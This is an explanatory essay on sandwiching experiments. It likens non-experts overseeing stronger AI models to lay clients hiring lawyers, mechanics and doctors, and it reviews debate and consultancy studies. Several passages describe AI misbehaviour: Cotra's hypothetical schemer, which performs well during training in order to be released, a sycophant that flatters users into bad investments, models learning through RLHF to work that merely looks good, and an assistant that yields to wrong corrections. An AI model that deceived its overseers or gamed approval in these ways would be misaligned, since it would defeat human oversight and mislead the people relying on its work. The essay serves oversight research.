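# Non-expert managers overseeing experts as a model for sandwiching experiments

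## What is a sandwiching experiment, and how did lay managers come into it?

A sandwiching experiment tests whether non-experts can supervise an AI model that is better at the task than they are and get reliable work out of it. The model's ability lies between theirs and that of experts, who judge the result at the end. Researchers run these experiments to prepare for a time when AI systems outperform every expert and nobody is left who can check the result.

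Business owners have long been in the supervisors' position. An owner who needs a contract with a supplier hires a lawyer to write it. The owner knows roughly what the deal should achieve but has no legal training, and so could sign a draft with a ruinous clause in it. Economists call the owner the principal, the person who wants work done, and the lawyer the agent, the person (or, with AI, the system) that does it for them. An owner who lacks the knowledge to judge the draft is a lay principal, while one who has practised contract law is an expert principal. The economic theory of principals and agents, which dates from the 1970s, deals mostly with two problems that often occur together: the agent knows more than the principal, and the agent wants something else. The problems can also occur separately. For example, an honest lawyer can misunderstand what the owner wants, and the owner will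 not notice the mistake when reading the draft.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in a March 2021 post titled *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She started with health advice. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, was trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But when someone asked it a medical question, it tended to continue the text in the voice of a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get the best advice it can give, and how they could tell that they were getting it.

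Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it is, or could become, better at a particular task than some sizeable group of people, such as the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that by this standard GPT-3 might be superhuman at almost anything people write about. Cotra agreed that the label was awkward and replied that she was looking for areas where a model's lacklustre performance seems to come mostly from misalignment rather than a lack of capability.

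The tasks also had to be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple algorithm or fixed rule can score the answers well enough to train on. Health advice and story-writing are fuzzy in this sense. In Go, by contrast, every game ends in a win or a loss, and that signal alone was enough to train the program AlphaGo Zero, which plays moves that top professionals might not recognise as good.

Her recipe was to find a fuzzy task on which a model sits between a less capable and a more capable set of humans, and then to work out how the less capable set could reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. She sketched three projects:

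- Expert software engineers fine-tune a model (train it further) to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code then try to get the same performance out of it.
- Specialists in a field such as economics or physics fine-tune a model to answer long-form questions. People who know very little about the field try to match them.
- People fluent in English and French fine-tune a model to translate between the two. People who are fluent in one language and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it, try to do as well.

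Cotra guessed that the weaker group would need some mix of four kinds of help. Models could explain technical terms to them, or find and summarise relevant papers. Many people could each work on part of a problem. The model under supervision could explain its reasons in simpler terms, connected to what its supervisors already understand. Researchers could train the supervisors and learn to separate their good judgments from their mistakes.

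A company with a product to sell would hire the best overseers it could find, but Cotra wanted researchers to deliberately do without them. The closest precedent she could name was a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written, but not really beyond what the paid raters could evaluate. She proposed sandwiching as a way to go beyond what such raters could evaluate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, traces the idea to 2019 work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

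### Three roles and two loops

A reviewer who returned to Cotra's post about twenty months later found little sandwiching work, and suspected that handicapping a model for the sake of understanding appealed to people less than tuning one to do something useful. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic then turned Cotra's proposal into a full experimental design and ran a first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

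Scalable oversight is supervision of AI systems that keeps working when they outperform their supervisors at the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for a milder problem, in which people know how to evaluate a goal but can't do so often. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. The staff would recognize their own phones, but they are busy, so the robot could only occasionally ask whether they had lost anything. Bowman and colleagues were concerned with supervisors who lack knowledge that the model has, which puts those supervisors in the lay principal's position.

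Their design has three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it reliably or to oversee a model doing it. The model has most or all of the skills the task requires but does not reliably apply them. The expert evaluators can judge the work and try in good faith to do so.

The experts contribute only at the end. The participants may not ask them for help or read what experts have already written. In the medical case, people with no clinical training would have to get sound advice out of a model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Participants may otherwise use the model however they like. For instance, they could ask it the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence, though Bowman and colleagues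 did not expect that to work every time.

A sandwiching experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, the participants keep trying and revising until they are convinced that the model does the task properly. The experts see the model only after that, and compare it with one they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method of supervision and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures are likely to do. The aim is a method that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, because there will be no expert to correct the result when systems are sufficiently capable. A business owner has only the inner loop, and so discovers a bad contract clause when the other side invokes it, if at all.

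The design also depends on distinguishing a model that can't do a task from one that can but doesn't. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable if a small or moderate intervention, such as a few worked examples or further training on a moderate amount of good data, gets it to perform well. That little help could hardly teach the skill from nothing, so the model must already have had most of it. They call a capable model misaligned if it still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. A lawyer who never learned contract law is incapable, and even a clever client won't get a good contract from them. A lawyer who knows the law but still hands over a poor contract is misaligned, whether the cause is malice, a misunderstanding or something else.

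In their own trial, they loosened the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key instead of expert evaluators. The three roles are still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies them to people who want a website built but cannot fully specify it or check the result. Its expert evaluator also takes no part until the model has produced its document.

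### A lawyer in the comments

Cotra's post was about less capable and more capable humans, and her examples were online workers and people who cannot code. She did not mention managers. In the comments, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the comparison with clients and the experts they hire.

Wentworth argued that human supervisors cannot reliably evaluate outcomes, so a model trained on their approval will learn to produce work that looks good to them, whether or not it is good. He thought that any project which measured its success by human feedback alone was doomed, and possibly harmful, since results optimised to look good to people would also look good to investors. He found sandwiching the most promising part of the post because it addresses this problem directly. He stressed that training must involve neither the experts nor any data from them, and Cotra answered that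 she should have emphasised this condition more herself. Bowman and colleagues later wrote it into their design. Wentworth still put 80% on the prediction that, without major conceptual progress, nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over from one domain to another.

Cotra did not share his pessimism. She replied that he was assuming the problem was too hard for anyone to solve, and that people had not yet put in enough effort to know how hard it was. She said it might be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard.

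Wentworth answered that people had put in a great deal of effort, but not with AI. His example is a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner has a rough idea of what they want but knows nothing about contracts, while the lawyer knows all about contracts but not what the owner wants. The owner stands for the non-expert humans and the lawyer for GPT-3. The expert is a second, imaginary owner who also knows contract law. Solving the sandwiching problem would mean getting the ordinary owner and the lawyer to produce a contract as good as the one the expert owner would have come up with.

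Wentworth wrote that this kind of problem has been around for centuries and that he did not think anyone had a good solution in practice. He expected the expert owner to end up with a much better contract. He gave two more cases he had seen first-hand. A product designer who codes fluently does far better than one who has to rely on an engineer. And a customer who knows nothing about mortgages will probably get a worse one than a customer who understands them, even from a well-meaning salesman.

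That is one observer's testimony, without figures, and it supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. His cases suggest that a gap remains between lay and expert principals, but they don't show how wide it is, and lay people sign workable contracts every day. His mapping also differs from Cotra's projects because each side in his cases lacks knowledge that the other has. The expert owner does better partly because the same person knows both the law and what the owner wants. In Cotra's coding project, everyone can read the puzzle, and the people who cannot code have no private knowledge to pass on. Zhou and colleagues' website buyers are closer to Wentworth's business owner because each has a particular site in mind.

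Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, suggested letting the person who gives the feedback think for a long time. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert owner. That is impractical for human clients, but Shah thought AI might make something like it feasible. He pointed to iterated amplification, a training proposal in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model, each working on part of the question. Wentworth objected that this adds people but doesn't give any one person more time. Shah granted that he had been speaking loosely and said instead that perhaps a team of 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) copies of the owner could draft a contract as well as one expert.

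Cotra illustrated the intuition with the example of buying a house. A buyer with unlimited time would rate every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities for safety, price, walkability and so on. A buyer with many clones could have each clone rate one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the ratings into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and still others would compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Wentworth replied that the scheme therefore assumes problems can be split up. Cotra agreed, adding that it assumes in particular that the question "How good is the AI's proposed action?" can be split into sub-questions of manageable size.

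Nobody in the discussion claimed to know that one can. Paul Christiano, who had devised the scheme, wrote only that a large team might be as good as one person thinking for a long time if all went well, and that they did not know whether it would. House-hunting is easy to divide because each rating means something by itself. A contract is harder, because a cap on liability in one clause can make a warranty in another nearly worthless, and a clone who has read only the warranty will find nothing wrong with it. Still, Shah's reply limits what Wentworth's centuries of evidence about human clients can prove. No client has ever had even a thousand patient copies of themselves, so that evidence cannot show how much the copies would help.

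### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

Wentworth's mortgage salesman means well, and nothing suggests that his lawyer or his engineer does not. Half a year later, Cotra described an employer who cannot count on good intentions. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on the blog Cold Takes on September 21, 2021, she imagines an eight-year-old whose parents have left them a company worth $1 trillion and no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company as chief executive, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child goes to school. The child has no résumés to read or references to call, only an interview or work trial that they must design themselves.

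So much money attracts different kinds of applicants. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions, regardless of the later consequences. Schemers want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

The child could ask all the candidates to explain their strategies and hire the one who makes the most sense, but an eight-year-old cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. The child could hire whoever makes decisions most like the child's own, but an adult who faithfully does that will run the company as a child would, and it will probably fail. Or the child could give several candidates temporary control and see who seems to do best, but a sycophant will make sure that things seem to go well. A schemer can pass all of these tests by doing whatever it takes to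 get the job, and then change course afterwards.

In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for a person who trains a powerful model, and hiring stands for training, which searches a large space of possible models for one that performs well. Like the child, the trainer has to judge mostly by outward behaviour, because the inner workings of these models are largely unreadable. Cotra's example is a model that gives investment advice and earns approval whenever its customers appear to make a lot of money. A sycophant might learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the scheme collapses. A schemer would give good advice throughout training in order to be released.

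Wentworth's owner has to worry that a contract may look good but be bad. In the hiring analogy, the child also has to worry about the agent's motives, even when the work is good, because a saint and a schemer may do exactly the same work during the trial. Expert evaluators at the end of a sandwiching experiment can catch a sycophant, whose work fails once an expert examines it. They can do little about a schemer that works well for as long as the experiment lasts, as Cotra had already conceded in her March post. She called the hiring analogy imperfect and reported that more optimistic researchers find its characters too human, because they expect advanced models to act more like tools, without long-term goals to conceal.

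In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky looked for ways to improve the child's chances. The child might be able to read minds, as researchers may one day be able to read the inner workings of a model. The child might also be able to limit what the new executive knows or has authority to do, and still get the company run. Or the candidates could evaluate and criticise one another, so that the child only has to verify basic facts. AI researchers had already proposed a similar method called debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge.

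## How do people control experts they cannot evaluate, and what does their ignorance cost them?

Adults who hire experts are usually better off than the eight-year-old in Cotra's analogy. They can ask for references, sue, or rely on licences and professional bodies that other people maintain. Economists and philosophers have studied how much these protections help someone who cannot judge the work. A few researchers have measured how much clients lose by not being experts, by comparing lay clients with clients who are experts themselves.

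### The mechanic's bill

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. By contrast, shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine after drinking it. Car repair is the standard example of a credence good. If a garage replaces the engine and the car runs again, the driver cannot tell whether adding oil would have been enough. The driver can tell that the repair was inadequate only if the car still does not run.

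*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models three ways an expert can exploit a customer who cannot evaluate the work. The expert can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the customer needs (overtreatment), or do a cheap job and charge for an expensive one (overcharging).

Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic 20 and a major one 60. The major repair fixes any fault, while the minor one fixes only minor faults. The garage charges 50 for a minor repair and 90 for a major one. If the customer can see which repair the mechanic did, the mechanic earns 30 either way (50 − 20 or 90 − 60) and has no motive to choose the wrong one. If the major repair were priced at 100, the mechanic would earn 40 on it and would do it on every car. At 80, the mechanic would earn only 20 on it and would do the minor repair even on cars that needed the major one.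 Customers who know the costs can work out these motives from the price list, so a garage does best by charging the same mark-up on both repairs.

If the customer cannot see which repair the mechanic did, the same prices no longer work. The mechanic does the minor repair for 20, bills 90 and keeps 70. Replacing the engine would cost another 40 and bring in nothing extra, so the mechanic overcharges instead of overtreating. If the garage is also paid whether or not the car runs, the mechanic does only the minor repair on cars with major faults too.

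A liability rule, under which the garage must fix the fault, prevents undertreatment. The garage still has a motive to overcharge unless it sets a single price for all repairs. If one car in four has a major fault, the average repair costs 30, and competition would push the single price down to that level. Drivers with minor faults would then subsidise those with major ones. The single price works only if a second diagnosis is costly. Otherwise a rival could offer only minor repairs, at 25, and attract all the drivers with minor faults.

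Real garages do some of this. Many set standard times for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest may be a form of equal mark-up. Some hand over the broken part to show that they replaced it. But the model relies on the strong assumptions that customers know what each repair costs the garage and that a mechanic who gains nothing by cheating will be honest. It also leaves out differences in skill and in the effort experts put into a diagnosis, so it is a theory of dishonest experts and explains little about an honest mechanic who misdiagnoses the fault.

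In theory, either liability or a visible repair is enough to keep the mechanic honest. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested this in a laboratory market where participants played the sellers and customers. Liability, which guarantees the customer a result, made a large difference. Letting customers verify the treatment made only a small one, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. It is hard to guarantee results in services like medicine, where a patient can get the right treatment and still not recover.

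### Who else can restrain a professional?

Prices and guarantees are only part of what protects a client. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, looked at firms that hire outside professionals and give them limited authority to make decisions. Agency theory had mostly dealt with owners and managers, where the owner may not see what the manager does all day but could often understand it by watching. A shopkeeper who sat beside a tax adviser for a week might still have no idea whether the advice was good. Sharma called this problem knowledge asymmetry and argued that four things still restrain the professional.

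One restraint on a tax adviser is their own professional standards. They may refuse to file a doubtful return because of what they think a good adviser owes a client. The profession also trains its members and can discipline or expel them. The adviser's employer can have a senior colleague check the return before it goes out. Finally, the client can complain, refuse to pay or take next year's business elsewhere.

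Clients, colleagues and professional bodies can all control a professional, but only the client's control depends much on what the client can see. Colleagues and professional bodies have the knowledge that the client lacks, so the client benefits from their supervision without having to understand it. However, they may not share the client's interests. A hospital that profits from surgery has little reason to discourage its surgeons from operating, and a profession may protect its members' income. The client then needs some way to tell which professionals, and which professions, deserve trust.

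### What can a novice go by?

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a person without expertise could have good reason to believe one expert over another when the two disagree, which philosophers call the novice/expert problem. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) reviewed the same five and argued that using them reliably takes expertise.

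Arguments can help a novice judge experts even when the novice cannot follow them. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some reason to believe the first knows more. He warns that quick and polished answers can also come from coaching. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

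The value of agreement from other experts depends on how they reached their views. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a novice who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. A second expert who is equally reliable and judges independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, which brings the novice to about 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the second endorsement was certain to follow whether the claim was true or false. It multiplies the odds by 1, and the novice should stay at 80%, no matter how many other experts also repeat the first.

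To count experts properly, then, the novice must know how much they depend on one another. Levy points out that scientists depend on one another all the time, and with good reason. For example, a biologist may accept much of evolutionary theory on trust. The healthy amount of deference varies by field, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field can tell when there is too much.

Credentials help people spot impostors, because they show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. They help less in lasting public disputes, where both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

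Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A patient who doesn't understand the chemistry could still reasonably give less weight to a company-funded study. Levy objects that in a dispute each side accuses the other of bias. Climate scientists need grants and care about prestige, and a novice will struggle to judge how much those motives distort research compared with oil company funding.

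Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether one happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if the novice has no idea how they make them. Levy accepts that a track record can help a driver choose a mechanic, but only to a limited extent. If new brake pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

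Levy concludes that people do use all this evidence, but mainly to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the doctors it certifies, while someone who distrusts it will look to other institutions and their experts. His argument is strongest for disputes that have lasted for years, sometimes because one side works to keep the public confused. He notes that evidence novices could easily use would probably have settled those disputes already. Most people who need an electrician don't face such a dispute, and a licence and some satisfied neighbours can improve their odds of finding a good one. The brake pads are a harder case for Goldman because the customer cannot check the diagnosis even in an ordinary purchase.

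### Can money buy expertise?

John Wentworth, who later compared sandwiching with a business owner and a lawyer, argued in a 2020 post, *What Money Cannot Buy*, that even wealthy buyers cannot reliably purchase expertise they cannot recognise. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774. The same year, an English farmer protected his family against the disease by deliberately infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid almost any price for the farmer's knowledge, but plenty of healers claimed to offer protection and he had no way to tell which was right. A large reward would have attracted more of these healers without helping him choose.

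Readers of his later writing on the subject replied that some work is hard to do but easy to check. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come home. He could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that managed it, and let the organisations that wanted the money choose the engineers. This works only if a non-expert can recognise success, someone can achieve it, and the people who might try believe they will get the reward. On this view, Louis XV lacked a good test more than he lacked medical knowledge, since nobody in 1774 had a standard way to find out whether a treatment worked, such as the vaccine trials a modern government can run.

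The reply shows that Wentworth's conclusion is too broad if he meant it to cover every kind of expertise. But a politician who relies on the vaccine trial is still trusting the experts who design and interpret it. A test may also miss faults that nobody thought to look for.

Wentworth granted that people do outsource work successfully without understanding it. He thought this was mostly because they were buying something standardised, such as a simple will or mortgage, and because other experts can tell to some extent when a colleague is doing badly. He expected more trouble with custom work. His uncle, who runs a septic business, had paid a developer for an app to keep track of customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he had been unable to pick out a good developer beforehand, and he could not afford to have one developer after another build the whole app until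 he found a competent one. Paying only for success would have moved that risk to the developers, but he would have had to specify what counted as success and persuade good developers to accept those terms.

### How much do lay clients lose?

To measure the loss, researchers need to compare lay clients with expert clients who want the same service. An early Swiss study that Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite found that the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations. That fits the idea that surgeons sell unnecessary operations to people who don't know better, but physicians may also be healthier or more wary of surgery.

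*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared houses that estate agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. After adjusting for observable differences, it found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

A real estate agent has a reason to hurry a client. If the agent keeps 1.5% of the price, for instance, holding out for 3.7% more on a $300,000 house brings the owner an extra $11,100 before commission and the agent about $167. The agent may therefore prefer to recommend the first decent offer and move on to the next house. An owner who knew the market as well as the agent would see that the advice was bad.

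The comparison has two weaknesses as a measure of what ignorance costs. Agents may maintain their own houses better in ways that sales records do not show. An agent selling their own house also differs from a client in motive as well as knowledge, since the agent keeps the whole gain from waiting. The 3.7% difference therefore combines the cost of not knowing with the cost of relying on someone with different interests. But Levitt and Syverson found larger distortions where agents had a greater information advantage, which is hard to explain by better upkeep alone.

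Childbirth allows a cleaner comparison, because a physician who gives birth still depends on another physician. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) studied how often mothers had a caesarean section (surgical delivery). American insurers usually pay by the procedure, and obstetricians typically earn several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. Some hospitals in California belong to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that in this case also runs the hospitals and bears their costs. Nearly all its doctors earn a salary, and medical groups that stay under budget receive extra money, so the financial incentive there favours vaginal births.

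Johnson and Rehavi's model shows how a patient's knowledge should matter. In its simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery once the patient's medical need exceeds

z* − π(1 − p)/2p

Here z* is the level of need at which surgery becomes the right choice, π is the extra profit from operating, and p is the obstetrician's estimate of the probability that the patient can judge the advice. If the obstetrician is certain that the patient can (p = 1), the second term is zero and the obstetrician follows the medical standard. The threshold falls by half of π at p = 1/2 and by one and a half times π at p = 1/4. Lay patients therefore get some protection when the obstetrician is unsure how much they know. If vaginal births are more profitable, π is negative, and uninformed patients get too few caesareans.

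To test this, Johnson and Rehavi matched California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed physicians. They kept first births to mothers aged 24 to 45 in families where at least one parent had a college degree. That left 582,528 births, 3,286 of them to physicians. Before any adjustment, the shares of mothers who had a caesarean were:

| | Physician mothers | Other mothers |
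|---|---|---|
| Hospitals not owned by the HMO | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| HMO-owned hospitals | 31.0% | 26.1% |

Outside the HMO's hospitals, adjusting for age, medical risks and other differences widened the gap to 2.14 percentage points, making physicians about 7% less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean. Comparing mothers within the same hospital reduced the gap to 1.68 points, so about a fifth of it was due to where physicians chose to give birth. The gap came entirely from caesareans that doctors decided on after labour had begun, so it can't be explained by other mothers being keener to schedule one in advance.

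In the second row of the table, physicians had more caesareans than other mothers, which does not fit a general dislike of surgery among physicians. After adjusting for risk, Johnson and Rehavi found that physicians had the same rate in both kinds of hospital, while other mothers had more operations where operations paid better. Only 520 of the physicians gave birth in HMO-owned hospitals, so this part of the result is less certain. Obstetricians may treat colleagues differently for other reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit, but Johnson and Rehavi argue that none of these explains the whole pattern. Physician mothers and their babies had fewer health problems, which suggests that the mothers were not avoiding operations they needed.

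The 2.14-point gap means that, on balance, about two in every hundred of the other mothers had a caesarean they would have avoided if doctors had treated them the way they treated physicians. These mothers came from educated families and probably knew something about childbirth, so people who know less may lose more.

The evidence is weaker for managers, who have to direct an organisation full of experts rather than decide about one treatment, as patients do. Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, compared highly ranked American hospitals in 2011 and found that those led by physicians tended to have higher quality scores than those led by professional managers. Perhaps physicians make better decisions about medical work or are better at hiring other physicians. But Goodall compared the hospitals at a single point in time, and the best hospitals may find it easier to recruit distinguished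 physicians as chief executives.

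## What happened when non-experts supervised language models?

Most clients never learn how much their lack of expertise hurt them, so economists have had to estimate the harm from birth records and house sales. Researchers who already know the right answers can measure it directly by having people answer questions alone and with a model's help, then comparing both scores with an expert's.

### Ten recruits and a chatbot

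In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested this with ten participants from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five worked on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice exams for school pupils, university students and professionals. The other five worked on QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. A fluent reader can answer its questions after 15 to 30 minutes with the story, so the researchers set a five-minute limit to substitute for a lack of expertise.

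The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each participant answered 100 questions with its help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask it anything, and could wipe the conversation and start again if they suspected that it had told them something false. The average scores were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
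| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The share of the gap closed is the supervisors' gain from assistance divided by the difference between their unaided score and the experts' score. For MMLU that is (75.4 − 57.2)/(90.0 − 57.2), or about 55%. For QuALITY it is (76.8 − 48.6)/(93.5 − 48.6), or about 63%. These are rough calculations from the published scores, and Bowman and colleagues did not make them. The expert scores are the least reliable inputs, because the one for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would get and the one for QuALITY comes from groups of readers with no time limit. Copying the model's best answers would alone have closed about 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY.

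The participants learned how to question the assistant as they went. They came to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the question as a whole, so that a confident wrong answer would not sway them. Some asked whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and checked it against the text. The assistant usually gave in when a participant contradicted it, even if the participant was wrong.

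Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use. Because they scored answers against a key, they could only use questions with one right answer that somebody already knew. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which showed them what ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising a model on an unsolved problem don't get this feedback. It may not have helped much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions.

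The researchers also left out the strongest participant on each task. These two had outscored the model without help, at 84% and 89%, so the model's ability did not lie between theirs and an expert's. But leaving them out made it harder to see whether the assistant fails to help some people or even misleads them.

The confidence results are more worrying for anyone who has to act on an answer. When the researchers combined the four remaining participants' answers to each MMLU question, the group had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, which means about 16 were wrong. On QuALITY, the group was equally confident in 89 answers, and 88% of them were right.

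### Did the participants judge the model or defer to it?

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which suggests that they could tell when the model was wrong. *Confirmation bias* offers a simpler explanation for part of the gain on MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A person can score higher with a model's help without judging any of its answers. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of about 55%. Suppose also that the model gets 60% right on every kind of question. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, they will score 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real MMLU scores.

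The paper's reanalysis of the 2022 data fits this explanation. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. This may only be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it would be unexpected if cross-examination had produced most of the gain. A supervisor's own knowledge will also help less as models become able to provide all of the same information.

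The paper then reports two new studies with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the first, 192 people knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the people read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, participants could check GPT-4's long answers online, and some also had its advice on how to check them. After their research, both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

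### Two advisers who disagree

A supervisor who cannot question one adviser effectively might do better judging a debate between advisers, like Goldman's novice facing rival experts. A group at New York University tested this with human advisers, using the QuALITY stories.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), the first of these experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read a story, argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and pick out supporting extracts. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. The extracts made them more accurate, but the arguments did not. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave the judges up to five minutes for each judgment.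 Judges who saw only the story and the extracts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results. Nineteen people, twelve of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story, only short quotations that the debaters chose and the software marked as genuine. The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge heard from a single adviser who had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

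Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they erred because they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to quote that evidence. Honest debaters still missed useful evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, so better debaters might have raised judges' accuracy further.

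In the 2023 debates, judges could question the debaters and prolong the debate, so anyone who lied had to expect a reply. In the 2022 experiments, the exchange stopped after one or two rounds and judges could not ask anything. They could also skim the story, and may have learned more from it than from the arguments. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments were better than none, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two advisers were better than one. The results are therefore compatible. Debate may help people who depend entirely on their advisers but do little for people who can look at the evidence themselves.

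When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies. One reason was that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

Michael and colleagues' judges had no opinion about the stories beforehand, but supervisors often have opinions about the questions they ask. Later experiments took this into account. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 from the advisers' arguments, without access to the scientific articles. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged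 for about half the judges to start with a false belief about their subject. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4.

Each judge chose between two statements, one true, before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised the share who were right from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. This supports the 2023 finding that two advisers are better than one, and extends it to AI advisers. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and the judges in the debates started with more mistakes to correct. They also had no quotations they could be sure were genuine, which may partly explain why they did so much worse than the judges in 2023.

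Judges' confidence was again an imperfect guide to accuracy. Three quarters of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% for individuals to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not help. Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with weaker AI models. Debate helped GPT-5.2, but most of the other models did not improve significantly, so AI judges may be poor substitutes for human ones.

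### What does a model learn from approval?

None of these experiments used the supervisors' verdicts to train the model. Wentworth had warned that such training would teach the model to produce work that only looks good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested that prediction.

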